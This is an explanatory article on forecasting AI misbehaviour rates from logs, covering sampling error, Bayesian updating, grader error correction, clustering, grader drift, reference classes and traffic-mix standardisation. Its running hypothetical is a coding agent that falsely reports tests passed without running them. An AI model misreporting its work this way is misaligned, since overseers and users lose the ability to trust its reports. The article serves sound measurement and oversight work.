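# Forecasting an AI system's behaviour from recent logs and base rates

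## The forecasting problem and the two records

Companies that run AI systems usually keep logs of what users asked, what the system answered and what it did. A team can use these logs to count how often the system does something, such as refusing a harmless request or inventing a source, and to estimate how often it will do so next week. Insurers and weather services have made forecasts of this sort for generations. An added difficulty with AI systems is that developers replace the model, rewrite its instructions or give it new tools every few weeks, so the older logs come from a somewhat different system than the one now running.

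A hypothetical coding agent, an AI system that edits software and runs commands with little supervision, occasionally reports that tests passed when it never ran them. Graders, the people or programs that check logged tasks for this behaviour, found it in 200 of 10,000 tasks under earlier versions (the long record) and in 12 of 200 tasks since the last update (the short record). The behaviour rate, the share of tasks in which the behaviour occurs, is therefore 2% in the long record and 6% in the short one. The forecasting problem is to estimate the rate for next week's tasks.

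Two forecasts are easy to make. The base-rate forecast is 2%, on the assumption that next week will look like the long record. The persistence forecast is 6%, on the assumption that next week will look like the latest window of logs. In a week of 1,000 tasks, that is the difference between 20 false reports and 60, enough to change how many reviewers the team needs, whether it rolls back the update, and whether it releases the next version on schedule. Some teams don't base such decisions on a forecast. According to *Screen Before You Serve* (2026), developers at the bank Nubank screen customer-service agents in simulated conversations before release but still base deployment decisions on what happens with real customers.

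Forecasts this crude can be more accurate than one might expect. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) tested a far more elaborate method on GPT-5.4, one of OpenAI's models for ChatGPT. One baseline was the preceding model's rate, carried forward unchanged. The elaborate method did better than this baseline in 11 of 20 categories of misbehaviour, but its average score across categories was no better. The previous rate is hard to beat when little changes, and nine of the 20 rates moved by less than a factor of 1.5 between the two models.

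### What a forecast has to fix in advance

"Six per cent" can be marked right or wrong only once the team has specified what it measures. The team first has to define the behaviour, including whether it counts if the agent ran half the tests and reported that all of them passed. Then it has to choose the unit. If a task takes 50 turns (single messages or actions) and one of them contains a false report, the rate is one in one by task and one in fifty by turn. The team also has to name the system and its version, including the instructions and tools around the model, since a change to any of these can change the rate. It has to set a time horizon, such as the seven days from Monday. Finally, the same grader has to judge the old logs, the new logs and next week's, because a stricter grader would raise the measured rate even if the agent hadn't changed.

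For the GPT-5.4 forecasts, Williams and colleagues listed their 20 categories beforehand and chose to count individual assistant replies, or turns. They restricted the measurement to a defined slice of ChatGPT traffic from day 7 to day 21 after release, and froze the written instructions for the model that graded the replies. They registered their first predictions on March 6, 2026, before the release. On April 20, after the release, they filed revised predictions from an improved version of their method. By their account, nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day. The revised predictions were therefore made after the event but without knowledge of the results, which is a weaker guarantee than predicting in advance but still prevents people from fitting their predictions to the outcomes.

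The base rate needs to be recorded with the same care. In the fabricated facts category, the team had registered the previous model's rate as 74 per 100,000 turns when it was 267.7. The error made the simple forecast look worse than it was, and so made the new method look better by comparison. The team found the error only after seeing the outcomes, then corrected it and published both versions of the comparison.

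### What chance alone can do

A recent rate can differ from a base rate because the system has changed, or because rates vary by chance in a sample as small as 200 tasks. The chance variation is simple enough to calculate first.

Suppose the update changed nothing, so that each new task still has a 2% probability of a false report. Probability here means the share that would turn up in an endless supply of tasks like these. The expected count in 200 tasks is the number of tasks times the probability, 200 × 0.02 = 4. "Expected" is a slightly misleading word, because exactly 4 turns up in only about a fifth of such samples. About 80% of them contain between 2 and 6 cases. The probability of 12 or more is

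$$P(X \ge 12) = \sum_{k=12}^{200} \binom{200}{k}\, 0.02^{k}\, 0.98^{200-k} \approx 0.0008,$$

or a little under one sample in a thousand. This treats the tasks as independent draws. If 40 of the 200 came from a single customer whose project has a broken test suite, the real figure is larger, perhaps much larger.

The standard error puts the same idea on the scale of rates. It is the typical distance between a measured rate and the true one that sampling alone produces, and for a rate $p$ measured on $n$ independent units it is

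$$\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}.$$

The standard error is 0.14 percentage points for the long record and 1.7 points for the recent one, twelve times as much. Roughly speaking, the true rate lies within two standard errors of the measured rate about 95% of the time. That puts the agent's old rate between 1.7% and 2.3%, and its new rate between 2.6% and 9.4%. Next week's result will have sampling error too. Even if we knew the true rate was 4%, the share in a week of 1,000 tasks would typically differ from it by 0.6 points.

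### Why one in a thousand does not settle it

It is tempting to read the calculation as a 99.9% probability that the update changed the agent. But one in a thousand is the probability of so high a count *if nothing changed*, and the team wants to know how probable it is that nothing changed, *given* the count. To get there it also needs a view on how often updates do this sort of thing. What somebody believes before seeing the new evidence is the prior; what they should believe afterwards is the posterior. Bayes' rule connects them, and in its simplest form it multiplies odds:

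$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio}.$$

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other. Seeing 12 cases in 200 tasks is about 210 times as probable if the true rate is 6% as it is if the true rate is 2%. If the team estimates from experience that the odds of an update causing a jump like this are 1 to 20, the posterior odds are about 10 to 1 in favour of a jump. With prior odds of 1 to 1,000, the posterior odds are still nearly 5 to 1 against.

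Coding agents change often and sometimes badly, so the more generous prior seems more sensible here, and it is reasonable to think that there has been a real change, though its size is still unclear. The 6% rate in the comparison above was chosen after seeing the data, and it fits 12 in 200 better than any other rate. That result is also about 85 times as likely at a true rate of 4% as at 2%, and only about 2.5 times as likely at 6% as at 4%. Somebody who thought before the update that a doubling was a good deal more likely than a tripling should still think so.

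Why someone looked at this window also matters. A team that watches 20 behaviours every week makes 1,040 comparisons a year. If every comparison had the same base rate and sample size as this one, chance alone would produce at least one count this extreme in about 56% of years. The windows people notice tend to be ones in which chance has raised the count above what the underlying rate would produce on average.

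The forecast is for next week, and the rate may change again by then if engineers fix the fault or a different mix of customers turns up. Williams and colleagues compared how much misbehaviour rates varied within a single model's deployment with how much they shifted from one model to the next. For the median category, the variation within a deployment was larger, though for the categories that moved most, the shift between models was larger. They caution that changes to the system's instructions during deployment complicate the comparison. Still, the assumption that a rate stays constant between updates and jumps at each one seems too simple.

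### Neglected base rates

Concern that people rely too heavily on the evidence in front of them long predates language models. In *On the Psychology of Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1972) gave 114 psychology graduate students a short character sketch of "Tom W.", who was orderly, dull in his writing and fond of science-fiction touches, and asked how likely he was to be studying each of nine subjects. More than 95% ranked computer science above humanities and education, although another group had estimated that about 7% of students were in computer science and about 20% in humanities and education. The psychology students relied on the sketch even though they thought poorly of the kind of personality test behind it.

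A second experiment in the same paper allows a more exact check. Subjects read descriptions of people who, they were told, had been picked at random from a pool of 100 professionals. One group was told that the pool held 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and the other was told the reverse. By Bayes' rule, if the first group puts the chance that a described person is an engineer at 50%, the second group should put it at about 84%. The average answers were 50% and 55%. With no description at all, people used the proportions correctly. When the description was written to carry no information about the man's profession, they ignored the proportions, and the median answer in both groups was 50%.

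A dozen transcripts in which an agent brazenly claims to have run tests are at least as vivid as a sketch of Tom W., and a team that has just read them will probably overreact. But the team's situation differs from the experiments in two ways. In the engineer experiment, the base rate clearly applied because the instructions specified the pool, whereas after an update it is unclear whether the new agent belongs to the old pool. The recent rate of 12 in 200 is also a frequency, which makes it far better evidence than a psychologist's impression, so ignoring it would be a mistake too.

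In a later report, *Intuitive Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) separated singular information, about the case at hand, from distributional information, about how similar cases turned out. They noted that distributional information is not the same as a Bayesian prior. It is a kind of data, whereas a prior is whatever one knew first. If an engineer reads this week's logs before opening the archive, the 6% from the logs is part of her prior and the 2% from the archive is new evidence. If she does the sums properly, she reaches the same estimate as if she had read the archive first.

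Their remedy was to move the intuitive estimate towards the class average, and to move it further when the outcome is less predictable. In their example, a publisher expects a book to sell 12,000 copies in a category that averages 4,000. He thinks he could pick the better seller of two manuscripts 80% of the time. They convert that into a predictability of 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, so the corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000 = 8,800. They offered the procedure as a suggestion, and nobody had yet evaluated it systematically. For the coding agent, the same reasoning gives a forecast between 2% and 6%. Where it falls in that range depends on the size of the recent sample and on how much versions really differ.

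Forecasts of this kind rarely predict anything exceptional. Kahneman and Tversky accept this drawback, arguing that a fallible forecaster can catch a few exceptional cases only by raising false alarms about many ordinary ones, and that in most situations the false alarms outweigh the benefit. Safety may seem to be an exception. Alan Chan, in *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour* (2024), argues that underestimating a model's dangers may do more harm than overestimating them, since society bears the harm once the model is released. He also notes that penalising underestimates more heavily teaches forecasters to exaggerate. It seems better for the team to forecast 4% if that is what it believes, and to apply its caution when setting the threshold for rolling the update back.

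### Inside and outside views

The 1977 report also described an "internal approach", in which people work through the details of their own project, and an "external approach", in which they treat it as one of many. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, called the internal approach the "inside view", the name that lasted, and blamed it for over-optimistic forecasts because it bases predictions on plans and scenarios and leaves out the statistics of the past.

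The standard illustration is a textbook project from the 1970s that Kahneman recalls in *Daniel Kahneman: Beware the ‘inside view’*. Members of his team privately guessed that they would need about two more years. He then asked the curriculum expert among them about similar teams at the same stage. Around 40% had never finished, and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The expert already knew this when making the same two-year guess as everyone else. The book took eight years. Kahneman calls the outside view's accuracy in this case a fluke, not evidence for the method. He defends the method on general grounds, arguing that a good comparison class shows roughly where the answer lies.

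In the coding agent's case, an engineer might trace the 12 false reports to a new time limit on the test command. From this inside view, she could forecast a rate of 6% while the limit stays, or near 2% once she removes it. For an outside view, she would look up earlier updates that began this badly and check what the rate was a week later, and how often a confident diagnosis of the cause turned out to be right. Kahneman would start from the outside view's estimate and adjust it for the details of the case. She would have to judge which earlier updates are similar, and the forecast can change a good deal depending on her choice.

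## Turning logs into a rate

Both of the coding agent's rates depend on which log entries people looked at and how they judged them. If those choices differed between the two records, part of the gap between 2% and 6% may come from the reviewing rather than from the agent's behaviour.

### From log entry to count

Few teams can check every log entry, so they check a sample. A random sample of the whole week's tasks gives an unbiased rate, but reviewers often start with tasks that drew complaints. Suppose last week had 1,000 tasks, 50 of them with complaints. The reviewers read all 50 and find 8 false reports, then read a random 150 of the other 950 and find 4. Those 150 represent all 950, so the estimated total is 8 + 4 × 950/150 ≈ 33 false reports, or 3.3% of the week's tasks. The unadjusted rate, 12 in 200, is 6% because the sample contains a larger share of tasks with complaints than the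 week did. The team can adjust the rate later only if it recorded how each task entered the sample. Any such sample, even a random one, describes only that week's mix of users and tasks.

Teams also drop some entries before grading, such as crashed sessions, duplicates and tasks that the user cancelled. This biases the rate if the dropped entries contain the behaviour more or less often than the rest. Timeouts are the obvious risk for this agent, because it may be more likely to invent test results it never sees. If the team had dropped 20 timed-out tasks and half of them contained false reports, the full rate would be 22 in 220, or 10%. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) describes a similar problem in agent evaluations, where some set-ups finish more of their runs than others, so a ranking based on finished runs partly depends on which runs finish. A team can check for this bias by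 grading a few of the dropped entries.

Then the grader decides whether each remaining task shows the behaviour, and the team divides the number of flagged tasks by the total. It also matters which tasks the total includes. A task with no tests to run can't contain a false report about tests, so a rise in such tasks would lower the rate even if the agent had not improved. A rate measured in one unit can't always be converted to another. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) cites Anthropic's report on its Claude 2 model, which counted four harmful results among 328 prompts. Users receive responses, and a single prompt can produce both good and bad ones, so the rate per response could be quite different, and the published figures are not enough to calculate it.

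### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

A grader can miss a real false report or flag a clean task. Its sensitivity is the share of real cases that it flags, and its specificity is the share of clean tasks that it passes. The observed rate adds the real cases it catches to the clean tasks it wrongly flags:

$$\text{observed} = \text{sensitivity} \times \text{true} + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - \text{true}).$$

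Solving for the true rate gives

$$\text{true} = \frac{\text{observed} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}.$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for imperfect screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade other models' answers.

If a grader has 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, an observed rate of 6% implies a true rate of about 5.6%, but an observed rate of 2% implies only about 1.1%. The correction is much larger for the long record because almost all of its tasks are clean, and 1% of roughly 9,900 clean tasks is about 99 false flags, or half of the record's 200. In the recent window, only about 2 of the 12 flags would be false. The estimated increase is therefore fivefold after correction, compared with threefold in the raw counts.

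A grader that misses most cases causes the opposite problem, a reported rate that is too low. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a model grader for agents that handle customers' transactions and found a sensitivity of about 20%. If such a grader never raised a false alarm, a reported defect rate of 10% would mean a true rate of around 50%. The paper offers this only as an order-of-magnitude estimate, because it measured sensitivity by type of defect and the correction needs sensitivity by turn. If a grader this weak reports no cases, that is only weak evidence that defects are rare.

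In practice nobody knows the grader's sensitivity and specificity exactly. The team estimates them from a calibration set, a group of tasks that people have labelled and the grader has also judged. Write $p$ for the observed rate in $n$ tasks, $\theta$ for the corrected rate, $q_1$ and $q_0$ for sensitivity and specificity, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ for the numbers of real cases and clean tasks in the calibration set. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected rate, which is the square of its standard error, as

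$$\frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\dfrac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\dfrac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}{(q_0+q_1-1)^2}.$$

Suppose the grader was right on 297 of 300 clean tasks and 45 of 50 real cases. The standard error of the recent rate rises only from 1.7 to 2.0 percentage points, but that of the base rate rises from 0.14 to about 0.66, almost entirely because specificity was estimated from just three mistakes. The archive's 10,000 tasks don't reduce that uncertainty, so the team would learn more by having people label another thousand clean tasks.

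A calibration set that is good enough for common behaviours can be useless for rare ones. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the same correction to estimate how often pairs of review comments were similar, with a sensitivity of 61 in 70 and a specificity of 91 in 94. Those figures would turn an observed rate of 2% into an estimated true rate of about −1.4%.

The gap between the two rates is easier to estimate than either rate alone. Subtracting one corrected rate from the other cancels most of the error in specificity, and leaves the observed gap of 4 points divided by 0.89, or about 4.5 points. This only works if the grader makes mistakes at the same rates on the old and new versions. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this condition on two small models' answers to exam questions, using sensitivity plus specificity minus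 1, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that is guessing. On biology questions, one grader scored 0.09 on the first model's answers and 0.38 on the second's. Using one calibration for both models could even reverse the comparison, with a confidence interval that excluded the true difference. An updated agent might word its false reports more plausibly than the old one, so the calibration set should include tasks from both.

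### Failures that come in bunches

The standard errors so far treat every task as a separate draw, but the fifth false report from one user's broken test suite adds little to what the first four showed. The intraclass correlation, written ρ, measures this bunching as the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between sessions. It is 0 when tasks from the same session are no more alike than any others, and 1 when every task in a session turns out the same way. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, sets out the usual correction, which comes from survey sampling. With $m$ tasks per session, the variance of the measured rate grows by the design effect,

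$$1 + (m-1)\rho,$$

and dividing the number of tasks by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

If the agent's 200 recent tasks came from 40 sessions of 5, and ρ is 0.25, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.25 = 2, so the 200 tasks give as much information as 100 independent ones. The two-standard-error rule works badly for rates near zero, so Anglin recommends alternatives such as the Wilson interval. Its midpoint is the rate after adding about four imaginary tasks, half of them with the behaviour. If the behaviour appeared in 12 of 200 independent tasks, the 95% Wilson interval would run from 3.5% to 10.2%. At the same rate with an effective sample of 100, it would run from 2.8% to 12.5%.

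This weakens the case that the update changed the agent. If the true rate were still 2%, the probability of a count this high would rise from a little under one in a thousand to about one in 65, or 1.5%. That figure comes from treating the result as 6 cases in 100 tasks, which *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* calls a rough first approximation. It recommends a beta-binomial model instead, in which each session has its own underlying rate. For these numbers, that model also gives about 1.5%. The likelihood ratio in favour of a jump to 6% falls from 210 to roughly 15. With prior odds of 1 to 20, the odds of a jump fall from about 10 to 1 in favour to slightly worse than even.

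The ρ of 0.25 is invented, but similar values occur in practice. *Who Gets Named* (2026), which collected 20 model answers to each of its prompts, measured a correlation of 0.258 within prompts, so its 2,400 answers gave only as much information as 407 independent ones. But *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found almost no loss of information in votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare answers from two models, because hardly anyone there reuses a prompt. The team should therefore estimate ρ from its own logs. It should also group tasks at the highest level where failures might be related. If the 40 sessions came from only eight customers, and each customer's sessions share project settings, the team should group by customer, and the effective sample may be much smaller than 100.

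### When the grader changes

Suppose the true rate under earlier versions was 1.1%, and the grader, with 99% specificity, reported it as 2%. If its specificity falls to 97%, it will report about 4% for the same tasks. At 95% it would report 6%, enough to account for the whole apparent rise. Specificity can fall this much if the supplier replaces the grading model without changing its name, or if a colleague adds a sentence to the grading instructions telling it to be stricter.

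Behaviour can shift a lot between versions. Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, asked successive models to review the same research papers with the same instructions. The share of papers rated on the accept side fell by 52 percentage points between an earlier and a later version of Claude Opus, and by 53 between two Gemini models. Rerunning the same version moved at most five papers across the threshold, so ordinary randomness can't explain these drops. Telling both Opus versions to accept roughly 30% of papers widened the gap between them to 79 points. The two versions still ranked the papers fairly similarly, with a correlation of 0.73, and differed mostly in how good a paper had to be for them to accept it.

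*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared three pairs of successive open-weight models as graders of research proposals and found that the newer model was not consistently stricter. One newer model was more lenient, and another was stricter on specially built test cases but not clearly so on ordinary ones. The third gave 93% of the proposals the same score. Calibration can correct a shift in the overall level of scores. If the new grader ranks the cases differently, the old ones need regrading. A grader that gives nearly everything the same score should not be used.

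Reviewing a paper is a much vaguer task than deciding whether a test command ran. A short program can check the command log, using a standard that changes only if someone edits it. The agent's grader will probably drift less than these reviewers did, at least on the clear cases. But the grader still has to judge what counts as claiming that tests passed, and when the behaviour rate is 2%, a small drift on clean tasks is enough to distort the measured rate.

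The most direct remedy is to regrade the old logs with the current grader. A random sample of 2,000 of the 10,000 logs would be enough to give a base rate with a standard error of 0.3 percentage points, not counting calibration error. Using the old grader on the new logs may not be possible. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay scoring, lost access to one model version partway through when the provider restricted it.

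An anchor set, a fixed collection of tasks with human labels, gives earlier warning of grader changes between regradings. The current grader rescores the tasks at regular intervals, and since neither the tasks nor the labels change, a shift in the scores must come from the grader. In the essay study, rescoring 20 anchor essays detected four of five shifts between versions. Detecting subtler changes takes more anchors and more frequent rescoring. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) simulated monitoring a stream of assistant answers during a real change of grader. The method detected the change in all 60 runs with 200 anchors and one rescored after every five answers, but in only four runs with 50 anchors and one rescored after every 20 answers.

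Even 200 clean anchors may be too few for the coding agent. A fall in specificity from 99% to 97% would raise the expected number of false flags from two to six, which is hard to tell from chance. With 1,000 anchors, the expected number would rise from 10 to 30. Ordinary log entries should make up most of the set, because Zhang and Yang found one shift nearly three times as large on constructed anchors as on natural proposals.

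### Users' standards also move

Counting complaints doesn't avoid these difficulties, because users know what they wanted but their standards can change. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, found that users' standards rose while the models they judged stayed the same. On Chatbot Arena, a visitor writes a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The study used 1,260,967 votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, on pairs of models whose versions were fixed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against an average share of 17.1%. The share rose in all 14 pairs that had enough votes in both years, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

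Chen and colleagues checked whether the rise came from people asking harder questions. After they controlled for the language, content and difficulty of the prompts, it was still about 1.6 points a month, and for easy, single-question prompts in English it was 1.3. In case companies had changed how they served a supposedly fixed model, the researchers looked separately at models whose answers had kept a stable length, and found a rise of 1.16 points. Within periods when the website's voting page stayed the same, the rise was at least 1.03 points. A change in who was voting can't be the whole explanation, because the same voters became harsher by 1.9 points a month. Newcomers also had higher standards than earlier newcomers.

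Choices between the two answers were steadier. During 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend. People seem to have kept preferring much the same answers while becoming less willing to call either one acceptable.

The public data contain no prompt text, so the study could not compare votes on identical questions. It identified voters by network address, which several people may share. The data also don't show whether voters wanted better answers or had become better at spotting flaws. They end in August 2024 and come from people who enjoy comparing chatbots, who are not typical users.

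Still, at that pace, rejections of an unchanged model would rise by about five points in three months, which is enough to matter to anyone who tracks complaints. Complaints about the coding agent might rise for a similar reason if users who have caught one false report start checking the others. Chen and colleagues removed most of the drift by subtracting the monthly change seen in other fixed pairs, which cut the average trend from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. A company could do something similar by keeping an old version in service for a small share of users and tracking how complaints about it change. Raw complaint counts still help to find new faults and learn whether users are satisfied, but they are not a fixed measure of the agent's behaviour.

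### Running the same task again

An agent can also behave differently on the same task for no visible reason. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) ran six coding-agent set-ups ten times each on the same benchmark. The share of tasks solved varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run. The standard deviation was over 1.5 points even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness from the model's choice of words. Small early differences between runs grew into quite different approaches to the task. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, about 54% of the variation in scores came from differences between repeated runs, even after excluding runs that made no genuine attempt.

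When the team compares two versions on a fixed list of tasks, it needs repeat runs to know how large a difference chance can produce. For a sample of fresh tasks from the logs, the standard error already includes this noise. Repeat runs can still help explain the count. The team could restore the 12 flagged tasks in a test environment and run each ten times. If most produce a false report nearly every time, the cause probably lies in those tasks, perhaps in test suites too slow for a new time limit. If false reports are rare and turn up about as often in other tasks, the fault could appear almost anywhere. The 120 runs cover only 12 separate tasks, so the design effect applies to them as well.

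The grader needs the same check. Grading the same 200 logs twice shows how much the count depends on the grader's randomness. Averaging several verdicts on each log makes the count steadier but not more accurate, as *LLM Judges as Raters* found with essays. A grader that mistakes a skipped test for a passed one will probably repeat the mistake on most attempts.

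## Choosing the base rate

Even with perfect grading, the coding agent's history offers more than one base rate. Suppose the archive contains these groups of tasks:

| Earlier tasks | False reports | Rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All earlier versions | 200 of 10,000 | 2% | 0.14 points |
| The version just before the update | 27 of 900 | 3% | 0.57 points |
| One large customer, all versions | 16 of 400 | 4% | 0.98 points |
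| That customer, on the version just before the update | 2 of 25 | 8% | 5.4 points |

If that customer sends the first task on Monday, we could reasonably use any of the four groups to estimate its probability of a false report. This is the reference-class problem. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, explains that an event's probability can change with how we classify the event. People usually raise the problem against frequentism, the view that probabilities are frequencies within a class. Hájek argues that the rival views face versions of it too, including the view that probabilities are personal degrees of belief. An engineer who calls 3% her own opinion still has to explain why she relied on the previous version's record and not on the customer's.

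The narrowest class looks the most relevant, but it contains only 25 tasks, so the true rate could be anywhere from near zero to almost 20%. The broadest class gives a precise estimate of a slightly different rate. Averaging several classes often works better than picking one, though the forecaster still has to choose which to average.

*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical tools can't determine the right reference class for a single case, but can greatly reduce the problem for someone who makes many predictions. A team that tracks 20 behaviours could use each candidate class to forecast every week of the past year, then see which class gave the most accurate forecasts on average. The team should choose the class before looking at the recent logs. Otherwise, someone who wants to ship the update could cite the 8% rate to argue that the recent 6% is normal.

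### What counts as the same system

A team can use "the previous version" as a reference class only if it knows when that version began and ended. The model's name is a poor guide to this, since one name can cover many releases. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that offer models through an API, the interface other software uses to call a model. One name, deepseek-chat, covered ten releases in nineteen months. All nine companies also had dated or versioned identifiers, but only two published a list showing which version each general name currently refers to. *LLM Code Smells* (2026) recommends calling a fixed version and recording its identifier with every run. Those records also let a team divide its logs by version later.

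A fixed version keeps the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) the same, but the rest of the system can still change. Abraham and Bucknall list the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), safety filters, tools, the computation budget, and routing, which decides which model handles a request. The same weights can also run differently on different hosts. Together AI serves the open model gpt-oss-120b in a compressed four-bit format, while Groq doesn't disclose the precision it uses.

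How much a model reasons before answering can affect its behaviour as much as its weights do. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained a small open model on medical advice, varying how much of it was subtly harmful. With reasoning on, the model behaved like one trained only on sound advice until more than three-quarters of the training set was harmful. With reasoning off, the same weights produced steadily worse behaviour as the harmful share grew. Kaplan induced this change deliberately, so the effect may differ in size after ordinary updates. Still, if a team shortens its agent's reasoning, the old base rate may no longer apply.

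Sometimes the provider changes a model's reasoning. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that a hosted model's behaviour shifted between June and August, although the researchers had requested the same fixed version. One component of the bias halved, while a related component did not change. In June the model had reasoned on 59% of repeated runs, but under the configuration the researchers later recovered, it reasoned on all of them.

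Two periods can be treated as the same system if nothing changed that is likely to affect the behaviour in question. If every change created a new system, no system would have more than a few days of history. A new time limit on the test command clearly could affect false reports about tests, while a new greeting probably couldn't. In doubtful cases, the team can run a sample of tasks under both settings, but small differences take many tasks to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 3%, the team needs about 3,800 tasks under each setting.

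### When the traffic changes

An agent's overall rate of false reports can double without any change to the system if the mix of tasks changes. Suppose the agent's archive contains 7,500 short tasks with 75 false reports (1%) and 2,500 long tasks with 125 (5%). The overall rate is 200 in 10,000, or 2%. If only a quarter of tasks are short, the expected rate is 0.25 × 1% + 0.75 × 5% = 4%.

This calculation is called direct standardisation. The team divides tasks into strata, groups within which the rate is fairly uniform, and computes

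$$r_{\text{adjusted}} = \sum_j w_j r_j,$$

where $r_j$ is the historical rate in stratum $j$ and $w_j$ is that stratum's share of the traffic in the forecast period. The weights have to add up to 1.

The adjustment could greatly change how we interpret the coding agent's recent record. If 50 of the 200 recent tasks were short and 150 were long, their 6% rate of false reports should be compared with a base rate of 4%. If the tasks are independent, an unchanged agent would produce 12 or more false reports in such a sample about 11% of the time, compared with less than 0.1% under the old mix of tasks. The forecast for next week would then depend heavily on whether the agent keeps getting so many long tasks.

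To compare two versions, the team should apply the same weights to both. Suppose 1 of the 50 short tasks and 11 of the 150 long ones produced the 12 recent cases. With the archive's weights, the recent rate is 0.75 × 2% + 0.25 × 7.3% ≈ 3.3%. This estimate is fragile, because one more false report among the short tasks would add 1.5 points. Finer strata would match the traffic more closely, but many would contain few recent tasks.

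A total can also rise while every stratum improves, a pattern known as Simpson's paradox:

| Tasks | Archive | A later month |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 75 of 7,500 (1%) | 20 of 2,500 (0.8%) |
| Long | 125 of 2,500 (5%) | 300 of 7,500 (4%) |
| All | 200 of 10,000 (2%) | 320 of 10,000 (3.2%) |

Someone watching only the bottom row would consider rolling back a better agent. With the archive's weights, the later month's rate is 1.6%.

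The mix of real traffic can change enough within months to affect the choice of base rate. Anthropic's *Economic Index* (March 2026) reported that coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations on the Claude website between November 2025 and February 2026, while personal use rose from 35% to 42%. Winter holidays explained part of the fall in coursework, and new sign-ups brought in more casual users.

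In the same report, people who had joined at least six months earlier had a success rate about 5 percentage points higher than newer users, as judged by Claude itself. The gap fell to about 3 points when comparing people doing the same narrowly defined tasks, and was about 4 after further controls for model, type of use and country. Differences in tasks explained some of the gap, but most of it remained, so a team may need to stratify by user as well as by task.

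Standardisation can only correct for differences that the logs record. In the January edition, Anthropic (2026) estimated the task length, in human working time, at which Claude's success rate drops to 50%. The estimate was about 3.5 hours for API traffic and 19 hours on the website, though most of the sample used one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. It was 2 hours on the fixed tasks used by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. Anthropic points out that website users can split a long job into steps, correct the model along the way, and tend to bring tasks they expect to work. Two tasks that would each take a person five hours may therefore belong in different strata for reasons the logs don't record.

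### How far back to look

A longer history reduces sampling error but brings in older versions. Suppose the agent's true rate climbed steadily from 1% at the start of the 10,000 archived tasks to 3% at the end. The archive's average is 2%, but the rate to estimate is now 3%. A window's bias is the gap between its average true rate and the current one, and its typical total error is

$$\sqrt{\text{bias}^2 + \text{standard error}^2}.$$

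| Window | Bias (points) | Standard error (points) | Typical total error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last 500 tasks | 0.05 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Last 2,500 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Last 5,000 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.55 |
| All 10,000 | 1.00 | 0.14 | 1.01 |

The best window here is about a quarter of the archive. Economists find the same U-shaped pattern. In a simulated economy in *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026), a window of 80 observations beat windows of 40 and 160. *Forecasting under Long Memory and Nonstationarity* (2019) tried windows of 60 to 360 months for monthly inflation and found that 120 to 240 months worked best. Those lengths don't help a team whose agent is a year old, but the team can compare window lengths in the same way on its own past forecasts.

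Including data from before a known change can make an estimate more accurate. *Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* (2026) considers 250 observations before a sudden change and 250 after it. Averaging all 500 biases the estimate by half the difference between the old and new means. If a behaviour rate rose from 2% to 3% halfway through 500 tasks, using all of them would give a typical error of about 0.86 percentage points, compared with 1.08 from the latest 250 alone. The older tasks help because they reduce noise by more than they add bias. If the rate rose from 2% to 6%, including them would raise the error from 1.5 points to 2.2. The team doesn't know the true rates, so it has to judge from noisy counts whether the older tasks would help.

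Seasonal changes in use make it harder to choose a window of logs. Williams and colleagues sampled conversations from a broad period for their GPT-5.4 forecasts because a long window covers more kinds of use and is less affected by seasonal quirks. They later suspected that the most recent traffic would have worked better. Forecasters can use different windows for different quantities. Measuring the rate of false reports within long tasks may take a year of logs because such reports are rare, but a week is enough to measure what share of tasks are long. If next week is a school holiday, that share could be taken from the last school holiday.

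### A system with no history

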